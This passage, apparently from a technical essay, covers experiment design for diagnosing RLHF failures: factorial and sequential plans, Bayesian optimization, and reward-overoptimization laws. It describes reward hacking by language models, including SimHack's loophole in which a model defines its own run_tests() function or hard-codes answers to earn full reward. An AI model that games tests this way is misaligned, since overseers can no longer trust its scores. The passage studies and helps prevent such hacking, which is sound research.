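| − | + | − | + | − | − | 24 |
| + | + | − | − | + | + | 34 |
| − | − | + | + | + | + | 4 |
| + | − | + | − | − | − | 4 |
| − | + | + | − | − | − | 4 |
| + | + | + | + | + | + | 56 |

The four runs with a low KL coefficient have hack rates of 24, 34, 4 and 56, an average of 29.5. The other four average 3.5, so the main effect of K is 26. The same calculation gives 16 for W, 1 for T and 11 for D. A full factorial of sixteen runs would give the same values. The four effects sum to 54, the difference in hack rate between the healthy and failed recipes, as main effects always do when no three settings interact.

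The eight-run plan based on Daniel's work, which switches four settings on in turn and then off again, would find the same four main effects. But each of its estimates uses only four of the eight runs and has variance σ², while each estimate in the half fraction uses all eight and has variance σ²/2.

The weak reward model's main effect of 16 is an average of 1 and 31, and its effect is not 16 in any recipe. Krishnamachari warns against averaging over conditions that matter. In his simulation, a better scheduling rule shortened the average wait for a job by about 6 time units under light load and 71 under heavy load. Averaging the two would hide how much more the rule helps under heavy load.

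To find the interactions, the team treats the product columns like settings. The runs marked + in the WK column average 24 and the others average 9, a difference of 15. This is half of the 30 in the formula because textbooks halve interactions. But the TD column has the same signs as the WK column in every row. Since D = WKT, multiplying both sides by T gives TD = WK·T², and T² is always 1. The two interactions are therefore aliased, which means the 15 could come from the interaction between the reward model and the KL coefficient, from the one between temperature and the data, or from some of each. KD is aliased with WT in the same way, with a combined estimate of 10, and WD with KT, with a combined estimate of 0. That 0 could be two interactions of opposite sign that cancel.

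Most analysts would attribute the 15 to WK, because W and K have large main effects and T has almost none. They would be right here, but the eight results are equally consistent with attributing it to TD. If the team attributed the 15 to TD and the 10 to WT, it would predict a hack rate of 30 percent for the failed recipe with the KL coefficient restored, when the true rate is 5 percent. Running that recipe, which is not among the eight, would show which attribution is wrong.

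### Resolution

Statisticians summarize the aliasing in a fraction by its resolution, written as a Roman numeral. In the half fraction above, the product WKTD is + in every run and no product of fewer settings stays constant, so the resolution is IV. At higher resolution, main effects are mixed only with interactions among more settings.

| Resolution | What main effects are aliased with | What two-way interactions are aliased with | Example |
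|---|---|---|---|
| III | Two-way interactions | Main effects | Seven settings in eight runs |
| IV | Three-way interactions | Other two-way interactions | Four settings in eight runs |
| V | Four-way interactions | Three-way interactions | Five settings in sixteen runs |

Separating the six pairwise interactions among four settings takes at least eleven runs, because there are eleven quantities to estimate: the average, four main effects and six interactions.

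A resolution IV design needs at least twice as many runs as settings, so eight runs can cover at most four settings. Researchers sometimes overstate a design's resolution. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) proposes generating images in which features such as lighting and viewpoint vary independently, then analyzing which features affect a vision model's errors. It gives five two-level features in eight images as an example of a resolution IV design that keeps main effects unconfounded. In a design of that size, some main effects are aliased with two-way interactions, so their estimates are unbiased only if those interactions are absent.

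An analysis of main effects alone can still find faults. Sarkar planted two in a training set of simple shapes by always placing each shape at the same horizontal positions and leaving out most orientations. The analysis identified both, using a balanced pool of 5,000 images instead of eight. Training on data aimed at them raised accuracy from 49.9 to 79.0 percent. In a second experiment, a penalty that made the model less dependent on the background and the direction of the light also made it far more sensitive to camera angle, which a test of only the corrected features would have missed.

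### Responses that rise and then fall

Testing a setting at only two levels measures the difference between them, but not how the outcome varies in between. Gold reward often rises and then falls as training moves a policy away from its starting point. If a team tests one KL coefficient on each side of the peak, the two policies may have the same gold reward. The estimated effect of the coefficient would then be zero, even though a value in between would give a better policy. Repeating the runs at the same two values would not reveal this.

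Adding a few runs with every numerical setting halfway between its two levels can reveal curved effects. A KL coefficient, a temperature and a share of contaminated data can all be set this way, but a choice between two particular reward models has no midpoint. If the effects are linear, the average result of the midpoint runs should match that of the factorial runs. If the two averages differ by more than noise would explain, at least one setting has a curved effect, although the comparison does not show which.

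Measuring the curve itself requires at least three levels. Testing every combination at three levels takes 27 runs for three settings and 81 for four. Czitrom recommends a Box–Behnken design, which covers three settings in 15 runs. Twelve of the runs have two settings at their extremes and the third in the middle, and the other three all have every setting in the middle. A one-at-a-time plan for the same problem also used 15 runs, but the Box–Behnken runs were more evenly spread over the possible combinations of settings and made it possible to estimate interactions.

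### How common interactions are

The value of crossing settings depends on how often they interact. Experimenters usually count on three patterns: a few effects account for most of the variation (sparsity), main effects tend to be larger than interactions (hierarchy), and an interaction is more likely to be large if its settings have large main effects (heredity). Li looked for these patterns in 113 data sets from published factorial experiments, and the data support all three. The meta-analysis appears in Li's MIT thesis, *System regularities in design of experiments and their applications*, and in a 2006 article by Li, Sudarsanam and Frey.

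Interactions can matter even when hierarchy holds. Strong interactions were common in the engineering experiments that Frey's team had studied earlier. Seven settings form 21 pairs, so their interactions can add up to a large share of the total effect even if each is smaller than a typical main effect. Published factorial experiments may overrepresent systems in which someone already suspected interactions.

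Heredity supports attributing the 15 points in the invented example to the WK interaction, but it relies on main effects. An engineer who had only tried single changes to the healthy recipe would have seen four equal effects of 1 point and had no reason to suspect one pair more than another.

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger a software failure. They analyzed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared the results with earlier studies. Most failures needed only one condition, and none needed more than six. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions were enough to trigger more than 70 percent of the failures. Of 342 medical device recalls, only 109 had records detailed enough to count the conditions. Testing every pair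 of settings would have detected 97 percent of the flaws in those 109.

These counts partly support changing one setting at a time, because the most common faults had a single trigger, and changing one setting in a working system can expose them. But a one-at-a-time plan that starts from a healthy baseline never tests two settings at their new values together, so it misses every fault that requires both. The half fraction includes every combination of values for any three settings, so each failure that depends on three or fewer settings occurs in at least one run. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a guide from NIST, the US standards institute where Kuhn worked, recommends covering combinations of four to six settings for strong assurance, which would mean all sixteen runs for four RLHF settings.

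The comparison with software is limited because a software fault either occurs or does not, whereas the outcome of RLHF is usually a rate or an average that several settings can shift by different amounts. A count of triggers does not measure the size of these shifts.

Machine learning would be a closer comparison, and Dick and Lonsway (2026) collected data well suited to the question in *EXATUNE*. They trained classical models, such as random forests and support vector machines, with every combination on a grid of settings, 285,080 in all, for eight pairs of a model type and a dataset. They define the strength of an interaction as the share of the variation in scores that two settings explain together beyond what each explains alone. On a complete grid, this share is above zero unless the two effects add exactly, so a small positive value means little. They publish no values for this share,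 so the study does not show how common strong interactions are.

It does show that a team can find a good combination of settings without knowing how they interact. On seven of the grids, four standard search methods, each limited to 100 trials, came within 0.0011 to 0.0022 of the best score on average, after trying at most 2.1 percent of the combinations. But few teams can afford 100 RLHF runs, and Dick and Lonsway stress that such searches miss unstable regions and interactions.

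### A half fraction of a coding agent

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, used the same half fraction as the invented example. They wanted to know which of four additions helped a coding agent write input files for GEOS, a program that simulates flows and stresses in underground rock:

- R, a search tool for the simulator's documentation
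- S, a check that stops the agent from finishing with an invalid file
- X, the same check as a tool the agent can call while it works
- M, a short cheat sheet in the agent's instructions

Researchers testing additions to an agent rejected a one-at-a-time ablation because it could miss additions that help only in combination. They ran each of eight configurations three times on 17 tasks and scored the agent's files from 0 to 1 by how closely they matched a reference solution.

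The agent scored 0.910 with no additions and 0.921 with X and M, the highest score of the eight combinations. The main effects were −0.037 for R (the search tool), +0.011 for X, +0.008 for M and −0.008 for S. The published averages also give estimates for the three aliased pairs of interactions: −0.010 for RS and XM, +0.007 for RX and SM, and +0.002 for RM and SX. Judging by the spread of the repeated runs, the standard error of each effect is about 0.009, so only the search tool's effect clearly exceeds the noise.

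Ho and colleagues also tested S, X and M together, a combination outside the fraction. Adding up the main effects predicts a score of about 0.923. The agent scored 0.911, and the difference is within the noise. So in this experiment, effects measured separately would have added up well enough. But the agent was already close to the highest score it could reach on these tasks, which left little room for any addition to help or for an interaction to show.

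### What cheaper experiments assume

The main objection to factorial designs in RLHF is the compute they require. For four settings, the half fraction takes three more runs than a one-at-a-time plan, or 30,000 to 300,000 more GPU-hours at the rate Lambert reports for large ablations. In return, the team estimates each setting's effect with a quarter of the variance and gets some information about interactions. A team that has enough compute for only five runs can't use the half fraction.

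The half fraction assumes that interactions among three or more settings are negligible. Suppose instead that the policy hacks its reward 56 percent of the time when W, K and D are all at their new levels and 2 percent of the time otherwise, whatever the temperature. Only the last of the eight runs fails. Temperature has no effect, but its estimated main effect is 13.5, the same as for the three settings that cause the failure. All three pairs of interactions also come out at 13.5. Because every setting is new in the only failed run, the team cannot tell that temperature is irrelevant. The full factorial would show that it is, because it also tests the new levels of W, K and D at the old temperature.

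A team can also save compute by running the whole design on a small model or with short training. This assumes that the interactions have the same sign and roughly the same relative size at full scale. The assumption can fail if a small policy is too weak to find the exploit, because its hack rate then stays near zero in all eight runs and the settings appear not to interact. The team can partly test the assumption by repeating a few of the recipes at full scale, including one they expect to fail based on the small runs.

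The coding-agent study gives a reason for such checks, although its original test used easier tasks instead of a smaller model. Ho and colleagues repeated three of their eight configurations on ten harder tasks. Adding X and M raised the score by 0.048, compared with 0.011 on the original tasks. Adding S and X raised it by 0.061, compared with 0.007, so the ranking of the two configurations reversed. Much of the gain came from preventing occasional invalid files, which score zero. The study did not run the other five configurations on the harder tasks, so the main effects there are unknown, including whether the effect of S is still slightly negative.

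Teams can also reuse expensive components, such as reward models. If the contamination in the invented example is in the preference comparisons, the eight policies need only four reward models, one for each combination of W and D. But any quirk of a reward model then affects both policies trained on it, so their errors are no longer independent. The estimated effects of W and D depend on four reward models instead of eight, so the σ²/2 formula overstates their precision.

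## The case for choosing each experiment after seeing the last

With a factorial design, a team commits to all its runs before seeing any results, when it knows least about the failure. With a sequential design, the team runs a small batch first and uses the results to plan the next one. The adaptive one-at-a-time plan is also sequential, but the team uses each result only to decide whether to keep or undo a single change.

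### Box and Wilson's method

The statistician George Box joined the British chemical company ICI in 1948 and suggested designed experiments to his colleagues. They answered, "Oh, we've tried that and it didn't work", as Box recalls in *Statistics as a Catalyst to Learning by Scientific Method Part II* (1999). They had planned very large factorial experiments that covered every factor they thought important, each at several levels. After a few runs the chemists could see that they needed much higher temperatures and pressures, that some factors didn't matter and that they had left out others, and the experiments soon petered out.

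Box concluded that industrial experiments differed from agricultural ones in that results came within days or hours and the runs usually followed one another, so each could inform the next. In 1951, he and the chemist K. B. Wilson published a method based on this, which statisticians now call response surface methodology.

Sequential testing begins with a small two-level fractional design to find the settings that matter. This is enough when a process is far from its best, because main effects are then likely to outweigh interactions. The experimenters then follow the path of steepest ascent, changing all the numerical settings together, each in proportion to its estimated effect, until the response stops improving. In Box's teaching example, one fractional design followed by steepest ascent raised a paper helicopter's flight time from 2.23 to 3.47 seconds in 21 runs.

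If the screening results are ambiguous, the experimenters add runs chosen to resolve the ambiguity. For example, they can use a fold-over, which repeats a design with every sign reversed. In the earlier plan with seven settings in eight runs, D = AB, and the estimated effect of D includes the interactions AB, CG and EF. When all the signs reverse, D changes sign but the products AB, CG and EF do not. The second eight runs therefore estimate the effect of D minus those three interactions. Averaging the two estimates gives the effect of D without the interactions, and half their difference gives the sum of the interactions. Both sets together take sixteen runs, but a team needs the second eight only if the first eight leave the result in doubt.

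Near the best region, main effects shrink and curvature matters more. For two numerical settings, such as the KL coefficient and the sampling temperature, the method fits

y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₁₁x₁² + b₂₂x₂² + b₁₂x₁x₂

Four factorial runs are too few to determine six coefficients, so the team adds five more: one with both settings in the middle and four axial runs. Each axial run moves one setting above or below its middle value and keeps the other at its middle value. The axial runs let the team tell which setting causes the curvature, which it couldn't do with midpoint runs alone.

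The first runs remain useful as later ones are added. Holms (1967), in *Designs of Experiments as Telescoping Sequences of Blocks*, worked out sequences for NASA in which experimenters fit a simple model to the first block of runs, then combine that block with later ones to fit a larger model.

Box compares this kind of investigation to detective work and a formal significance test to a trial. A detective can follow a lead that is only fairly likely to be right, without the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a court needs. By the same reasoning, a team that suspects an interaction can use one run to test it without first establishing that it exists.

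### A ninth run for the invented failure

The half-fraction experiment on the invented RLHF failure gave an average hack rate of 16.5 percent and main effects of 16 for W (weak reward model), 26 for K (low KL coefficient), 1 for T (high temperature) and 11 for D (contaminated data). Because of aliasing, an effect of 15 could come from the WK or TD interaction, and an effect of 10 from KD or WT. If each of these two effects comes from a single interaction, there are four possible explanations.

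A good ninth run is one for which the four explanations predict different results. Consider the failed recipe with only the temperature restored, so that W, K and D are at their failed levels and T is at its healthy level. To predict its hack rate, we start from the average and add half of each effect whose sign is +, or subtract half if its sign is −. The main effects give

16.5 + 8 + 13 − 0.5 + 5.5 = 42.5

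The WK interaction would add 7.5, because W and K are both +. Its alias, TD, would subtract 7.5, because T is − and D is +. Likewise, KD would add 5 and its alias, WT, would subtract 5. The third aliased pair, WD and KT, had an estimate of 0, so it adds nothing.

| Source of the 15 | Source of the 10 | Calculation | Predicted hack rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WK | KD | 42.5 + 7.5 + 5 | 55 |
| WK | WT | 42.5 + 7.5 − 5 | 45 |
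| TD | KD | 42.5 − 7.5 + 5 | 40 |
| TD | WT | 42.5 − 7.5 − 5 | 30 |

The formula behind the example gives 55, so if there is little noise, this one run is enough to show that both interactions involve the KL coefficient. Reaching that conclusion takes nine runs in total instead of sixteen.

Any of the eight untried recipes would separate the explanations by the same margins, but repeating one of the first eight would not separate them. Restoring the KL coefficient instead of the temperature gives predictions of 5, 15, 20 and 30 percent, and that run would also test a repair.

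The plan can tolerate little noise, because the two closest predictions for the temperature run are 45 and 40. If each run has a random error of 1 point, the team chooses correctly between them about 97.5 percent of the time. With an error of 3 points, this falls to 74 percent. Grading 1,000 test prompts already produces an error of about 1.6 points at these rates, before counting any difference between random seeds. The team needs repeated runs to estimate the noise. As Rocke (2025) explains in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, a half fraction of four settings uses all eight results to estimate the average, the main effects and the three aliased pairs.

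A single new result also cannot show how an effect divides between the two members of a pair. A hack rate of 45 percent would fit the second explanation, but it would fit equally well with WK supplying 10 of the 15 points and KD supplying 5 of the 10. If there is no three-way interaction, two more runs of the failed recipe would settle this, one with only the data restored and one with only the reward model restored.

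There was already some reason to doubt the three wrong explanations, because they predict impossible hack rates of −7, −12 and −22 percent for the healthy recipe with only the temperature raised. But additive formulas for percentages are often inaccurate near zero, so these predictions are weaker evidence than the result of a run.

The ninth run also helps with the harder case from the previous section, in which the policy's rate of reward hacking reaches 56 percent only when W, K and D are all at their new levels. Box calls such a combination a critical mix and notes that main effects and interactions describe it poorly. From the eight runs, the team would predict a rate of at most 42.5 percent for the failed recipe with the temperature restored, however it assigns each aliased pair, but the actual rate would be 56 percent. The team would learn that the failure doesn't need a high temperature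 and that two-way interactions assigned in this way cannot explain it.

### Bayesian optimization

A team with only a few explanations to test can choose the next run by hand. Bayesian optimization automates the choice, usually to find the best recipe. *Improving Accuracy of Interpretability Measures in Hyperparameter Optimization via Bayesian Algorithm Execution* (Moosbauer, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual loop. The program fits a statistical model, often a Gaussian process, to the results so far. The model gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for every untried recipe. A formula called the acquisition function combines the score and uncertainty into a value for trying that recipe next. The program runs the recipe with the highest value, adds the result to the data and repeats.

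A common acquisition function is expected improvement, the average amount by which a new run would beat the best score so far, counting a worse result as zero. For a normal prediction with mean μ and standard deviation s, and a best score of f*, it equals

(μ − f*)·Φ(z) + s·φ(z), with z = (μ − f*)/s

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal. Suppose the best recipe so far scores 0.70. One candidate has a prediction of 0.71 with an uncertainty of 0.01, and another has 0.68 with an uncertainty of 0.06. Their expected improvements are about 0.011 and 0.015. The program tries the second, because it might turn out much better than its prediction.

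Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, applied the method to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), tuning six settings, including the KL coefficient. To save compute, they searched with a small model and then trained the large one with the best settings they found. When the large model had 7 billion parameters, an average trial took 0.59 hours, compared with 8.8 hours for random search on the large model itself. After 48 hours of searching, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 79.7 percent, compared with 77.6 percent for random search and 75.9 percent for a standard recipe.

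This shortcut works only if the small model ranks recipes in the same order as the large one. Chen and colleagues checked five recipes and found a rank correlation of 0.90, which means one neighboring pair was in the wrong order. They also found that some high learning rates suited the small model but made the large one overfit. Five recipes are too few to show that interactions carry over between model sizes.

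### Stopping poor runs early

A search can also save compute by abandoning runs that look unpromising. *Efficient Hyperparameter Search for Non-Stationary Model Training* (2025) describes a procedure that pauses all the runs at a chosen step, predicts their final performance, ranks them, stops a fixed share from the bottom of the ranking and continues the rest. If a team starts sixteen runs, drops half of them a quarter of the way through and drops half of the remainder at the midpoint, the total compute is that of eight full runs.

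The savings depend on how well early results predict final ones. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) tested this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. In a grid of recipes, the one leading after about 20 percent of training was the eventual winner for Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but not for the 1-billion-parameter model. For that model, the eventual winner first took the lead at step 1,400, about 70 percent of the way through training, and the lead changed again at the last checkpoint before the end.

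Early stopping did worse when training had two stages. Chwa, Wu and Lu (2026, *Automatic Configuration of LLM Post-Training Pipelines*) searched over settings for fine-tuning on demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning, including the KL coefficient and sampling temperature. Four standard search methods found recipes with average scores of 0.573 to 0.599 when every trial ran to the end. With shortened trials, the same methods used about a tenth of the compute but reached only 0.510 to 0.539.

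The shortened trials stopped halfway through fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning began. The KL coefficient and rollout temperature had not yet taken effect, so the trials gave no direct evidence about them. Chwa and colleagues recovered most of the shortfall by adding a model trained on completed runs from other datasets. Their method reached 0.594 using 9.5 GPU-hours per dataset, not counting the earlier runs. A team facing a new kind of failure may have no completed runs to train such a model on.

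Reward hacking is a further problem because a recipe can look best shortly before it fails. With a weak KL penalty, the proxy reward may rise fastest at first and the hacking may start late. A team that ranks its runs by proxy reward will then keep this recipe and stop the safer ones early. Chen and colleagues' stopping rules would not reliably prevent this. They end a trial if, for five steps in a row, the KL distance grows by more than 15 percent per step or the training reward falls by more than 10 percent. They also end it if the reward stays at zero. A policy that earns a steadily rising reward by hacking, while its KL distance grows slowly, would not trigger any of these rules.

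### Finding a repair without finding the cause

Even with full runs and a trustworthy score, a search for the best recipe may reveal little about what caused a failure. In the invented failure, all eight recipes with the original KL coefficient have hack rates between 2 and 5 percent, so a search that minimizes hacking would probably stay among them. In those recipes, the weak reward model and the contaminated data each add only 1 percentage point, so the team would have little reason to suspect that either interacts with the KL coefficient.

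*Explaining Hyperparameter Optimization via Partial Dependence Plots* (2021) traces this problem to how Bayesian optimization samples. The program runs many recipes in promising regions and few elsewhere, so its model is unreliable outside the promising regions. But a plot of a setting's average effect weights all regions equally.

Moosbauer and colleagues measured the distortion on five mathematical test functions whose true effects they knew. After a quarter of the runs, the effects estimated from Bayesian optimization had errors 18 percent larger than those estimated from random search. The remaining runs improved the best recipe it had found, but also widened the gap in errors to 67 percent.

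They also tested a remedy that alternates between runs that may improve the score and runs that should reveal the most about the settings' effects. On the test functions, this brought the final errors to within 3 percent of random search. In a second test, they tuned neural networks on 15 datasets and switched to pure optimization once the estimates were precise enough. Reaching that precision took about 12 runs, compared with 23 for ordinary Bayesian optimization. The final classification error was slightly higher, at 19.9 percent instead of 19.4.

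Some designs aim to choose a good combination of settings under a fixed budget, without trying to estimate every effect. *Policy-Aware Design of Large-Scale Factorial Experiments* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for websites that have too many combinations of features to test them all. The design tests some of the combinations, estimates the rest by assuming that a few underlying patterns explain most of the results, and drops the weak options. It then compares the remaining combinations in rounds, halving their number each time.

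Google's *Quasi-random search*, part of its guidance on tuning neural networks, instead advises spreading the first runs evenly over the possible settings without reacting to results, and using Bayesian optimization later to find the best values. One reason is that an RLHF team that discovers a new problem, such as sycophancy, can go back and grade the evenly spread runs on the new measure. After an adaptive search, most of the saved policies come from regions that looked good on the original measure.

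Running experiments one after another also takes longer than running them in parallel. Google's engineers report, from what they call anecdotal evidence, that when many runs can go in parallel, an adaptive search rarely beats an evenly spread search with twice as many runs. They find Bayesian optimization much more attractive when a team can run only a few trials at once but many in sequence. The plan with a ninth run is a compromise because the first eight runs can start together, so the team waits for results only once before the ninth.

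### SimHack: predicting hacking before a run

A sequential plan can also use low-compute experiments to decide which high-compute ones to run. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) did this for reward hacking in RLVR. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode programming problems, leaving a known loophole in the tests. In the main version, the prompt mentions a function, run_tests(), without showing it. A model can define run_tests() itself, and the checking program then runs the model's definition, so a wrong solution can earn full reward. In the other version, the program accepts any code that passes the examples shown in the prompt, so a model can memorize their answers.

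The dataset covers 325 runs of 33 recipes and took about 9,000 GPU-hours to produce. For each run, Deng and colleagues recorded the onset of hacking, which they defined as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses hacked the reward. The hacking rate before training did not determine the onset. Some policies that hacked more before training reached onset later, and the same starting policy reached it at very different steps under different recipes.

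#### How the simulator works

SimHack does not simulate the language model itself. For each training prompt, it keeps the probabilities of three kinds of response: correct, hacking and other. One simulated training step goes as follows:

1. The recipe determines the prompts in the batch and the number of responses to each.
2. The simulator draws those responses at random from the current probabilities.
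3. It compares each response's reward with the average for the same prompt, as the training algorithm does.
4. It uses the results to update the probabilities for all prompts, including those outside the batch.

The update works on log-odds. Let Δ be the change since the start of training in the log-odds of hacking against "other" on one prompt. Leaving out a term that smooths the changes over time, the rule is

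Δ_new = Δ + ρ(A·Δ + b)

Here ρ depends on the learning rate. The simulator calculates A and b from the sampled responses, using parameters fitted to real runs. A strengthens or weakens a tendency that training has already produced, and b adds a new push, which can come from other prompts. A second value of Δ tracks correct responses in the same way. If a model starts with 1 percent hacking, 10 percent correct and 89 percent other responses, a Δ of 3 for hacking alone multiplies the odds of hacking against "other" by about 20 and raises the hacking rate to 17 percent.

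#### How well it predicted real runs

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the small model, all with the same recipe, then used it to predict the onset for eight recipes on the large model. They had trained the large model ten times with each recipe. For comparison, they used five of each recipe's real runs to predict the other five and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

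| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |

SimHack had the smaller error on six of the eight recipes and a slightly larger one on the recipe that put easy problems first. Both methods had zero error on the recipe with a lower learning rate, probably because hacking never became dominant there. In such cases, the study records the last training step as the onset. Without that recipe, the average error rises to 12.9 percent for SimHack and 26.9 percent for the other method.

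The comparison also shows how noisy the onset is. The onset in five real runs of a recipe differed from the median of five more runs of the same recipe by almost a quarter on average. An engineer who trains two recipes once each could easily rank them in the wrong order. SimHack avoids some of this noise by simulating each recipe 100 times.

The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, less than three runs of the large model, which take about 49 each. The simulator also needs responses sampled from the large model before training, 1,024 for each of 992 problems. The same sample can be reused for every recipe that starts from that model.

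#### Choosing the order of the training problems

Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to compare curricula, the orders in which training presents the problems. They designed several by hand to delay hacking and trained the large model on the four that looked best in simulation. For comparison, they trained it with a random order, with easy problems first, and with the problems most prone to hacking first or last.

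Across all eight curricula, the simulated and real onsets of hacking had a rank correlation of 0.79. On average, hacking began 96.6 percent later with the four chosen curricula than with the other four, and the share of correct solutions without hacking before the onset was 4.7 percent higher in relative terms. These real runs are good evidence that changing the order of the data can delay hacking, but weaker evidence that the simulator contributed to the gain, because Deng and colleagues trained none of the hand-made curricula that it had ranked low.

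A team can also use the fitted values of b to choose which problems to inspect, since they indicate where hacking is most likely to spread to other problems. A search for the best recipe alone does not provide this information. In the version with visible examples, the model answered the highest-ranked problem with code that returned memorized answers for a few specific inputs. Such obvious hard-coding was at first rarer than code that was simply wrong, but it came to dominate training.

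#### What it leaves open about interactions

The experiments varied model size, curriculum, learning rate and the number of responses per prompt. Deng and colleagues changed one of these at a time in the controlled tests of how well the simulator generalizes. Most of the eight main predictions combine a larger model with one other change. None combines, for example, a new curriculum with more responses per prompt, so the accuracy figures do not show whether SimHack can predict how those two interact.

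The sampling temperature stayed at 0.7 throughout. The dataset includes a KL coefficient of 0.01 as well as the usual 0.001, but this setting was not among the four components tested. There was no learned reward model whose quality could vary. Deng and colleagues also knew the loophole in advance and had a program to detect its use. A team with an unfamiliar RLHF failure would have to find a way to recognize the hacking before it could fit a simulator of this kind.

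## Whether reward model quality changes the effect of KL strength

The choice between one-at-a-time, factorial and sequential plans depends on how strongly the settings of an RLHF recipe interact. Researchers have studied the interaction between reward model quality and KL regularization strength more closely than any other. Their results show clearly that the best KL distance depends on the reward model, but there is less evidence about the KL coefficient, which is the setting an engineer chooses.

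### A law for the rise and fall of gold reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurements. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of annotators. This gold model picked the better response in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored its responses with the gold model.

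As the policy moved away from its starting point, gold reward rose, peaked and fell, while proxy reward kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL distance, the gain in gold reward under reinforcement learning closely followed

R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted to the results, and this β is not the KL coefficient. The same α worked for every reward model size, while β decreased smoothly as the reward models grew.

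To find the peak, we set the derivative of R to zero. The derivative is α − β log d − β, so log d = α/β − 1 and the peak lies at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

A smaller fitted β therefore moves the peak outward. Because the peak's position depends exponentially on α/β, even a modest improvement in the reward model can move it a long way. The formula does not hold very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep gain.

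For best-of-n selection, Gao and colleagues chose the formula R = d(α − βd) from results with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. They chose the formula for reinforcement learning after seeing all the main results, so its good fit is weaker evidence.

### Two reward models with opposite effects

This illustration uses invented values: α = 1 for both reward models, and a fitted β of 1/2 for the weaker and 1/3 for the stronger. The peaks are then at d = e and d = e², respectively, which correspond to KL distances of about 7.4 and 54.6.

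| | R at d = e | R at d = e² | Effect of moving further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker reward model, fitted β = 1/2 | 1.36 | 0 | −1.36 |
| Stronger reward model, fitted β = 1/3 | 1.81 | 2.46 | +0.65 |

Letting the policy move further from the reference policy eliminates the gain with the weaker reward model and increases it with the stronger one. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 0.65 − (−1.36) = 2.01, which is larger than either effect. An engineer who tested the longer distance only with the weaker model would rule out the best of the four combinations.

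The sign reverses because both distances lie between the two models' peaks. At shorter distances, moving further helps with either model. Going from d = 1 to d = 2 adds 0.31 with the weaker model and 0.54 with the stronger one. Beyond both peaks, moving further does harm with either model. A team that stays well short of both peaks can therefore change one setting at a time and still get the direction of the effect right.

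Gao and colleagues also used the law to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons during training. If the policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold reward is βd log k higher than with one reward model throughout. With the weaker model above and two stages, the gain is 0.94 at d = e and 2.56 at d = e², so retraining helps more when the policy moves further. These gains are calculated, not measured, and assume that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up.

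### Which settings the experiments crossed

The original study consists of several sweeps, most of which varied one setting.

| Setting varied | Held fixed |
|---|---|
| Reward model size | Policy of 1.2 billion parameters, 90,000 comparisons, no KL penalty |
| Number of comparisons | Reward model of 12 million parameters, no KL penalty |
| Policy size (1.2 or 6 billion) | Reward model of 12 million parameters, then of 3 billion, no KL penalty |
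| KL coefficient | Reward model and policy of 1.2 billion parameters each |

For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues also tested every combination of reward model size and number of comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that number, larger models generally improved faster as the data grew, so the benefit of a larger reward model depends on having enough data to train it.

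The study measured reward model size and KL distance jointly, because each reinforcement learning run passes through a range of KL distances, but it never combined different reward models with different KL coefficients. Whether its results apply to the coefficient depends on the sweep in the last row. In that sweep, gold reward depended only on the KL distance the policy had reached, regardless of the coefficient. A stronger penalty just made the policy stop moving sooner, much like ending training early.

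That result comes from only one size of reward model, and Gao and colleagues warn that it "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters". If it held for every reward model, the law for KL distance would also describe the effect of the KL coefficient.

Policy size had little effect on the KL distance at which gold reward peaked, although the larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from training. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same for both policies. The results were similar with the much larger reward model. These runs compared only two policy sizes, but they are evidence that some pairs of settings interact very little.

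In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a much stronger effect of model size. They tested DPO and two related methods, none of which uses a separate reward model, at every combination of seven KL coefficients and three model sizes. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries. With the same coefficients, the 1-billion-parameter model reached much larger KL distances than the larger models and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized less, and with one of the methods hardly at all.

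The two findings are compatible. In DPO, the log-ratio between the trained model and its reference serves as the reward, so a larger model may provide a better reward as well as a more capable policy. Rafailov and colleagues could not vary reward quality and policy capability separately. They also found that Gao's formula fitted their win rates well, but that a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well. Such data can show that performance peaks without determining the exact shape of the curve.

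### A joint law for preference data and KL budget

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. If a team has M comparisons and lets the policy move a KL distance of at most K, the largest achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

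√min(log M, K)

Their proof treats optimization as picking one response from a large pool. The gold rewards of the responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and for any given prompt, a share p of the responses is suitable. The KL budget and the data each cap the gain Δ.

For the KL budget, the starting policy picks responses without using their rewards. A general inequality for KL divergence then gives Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K).

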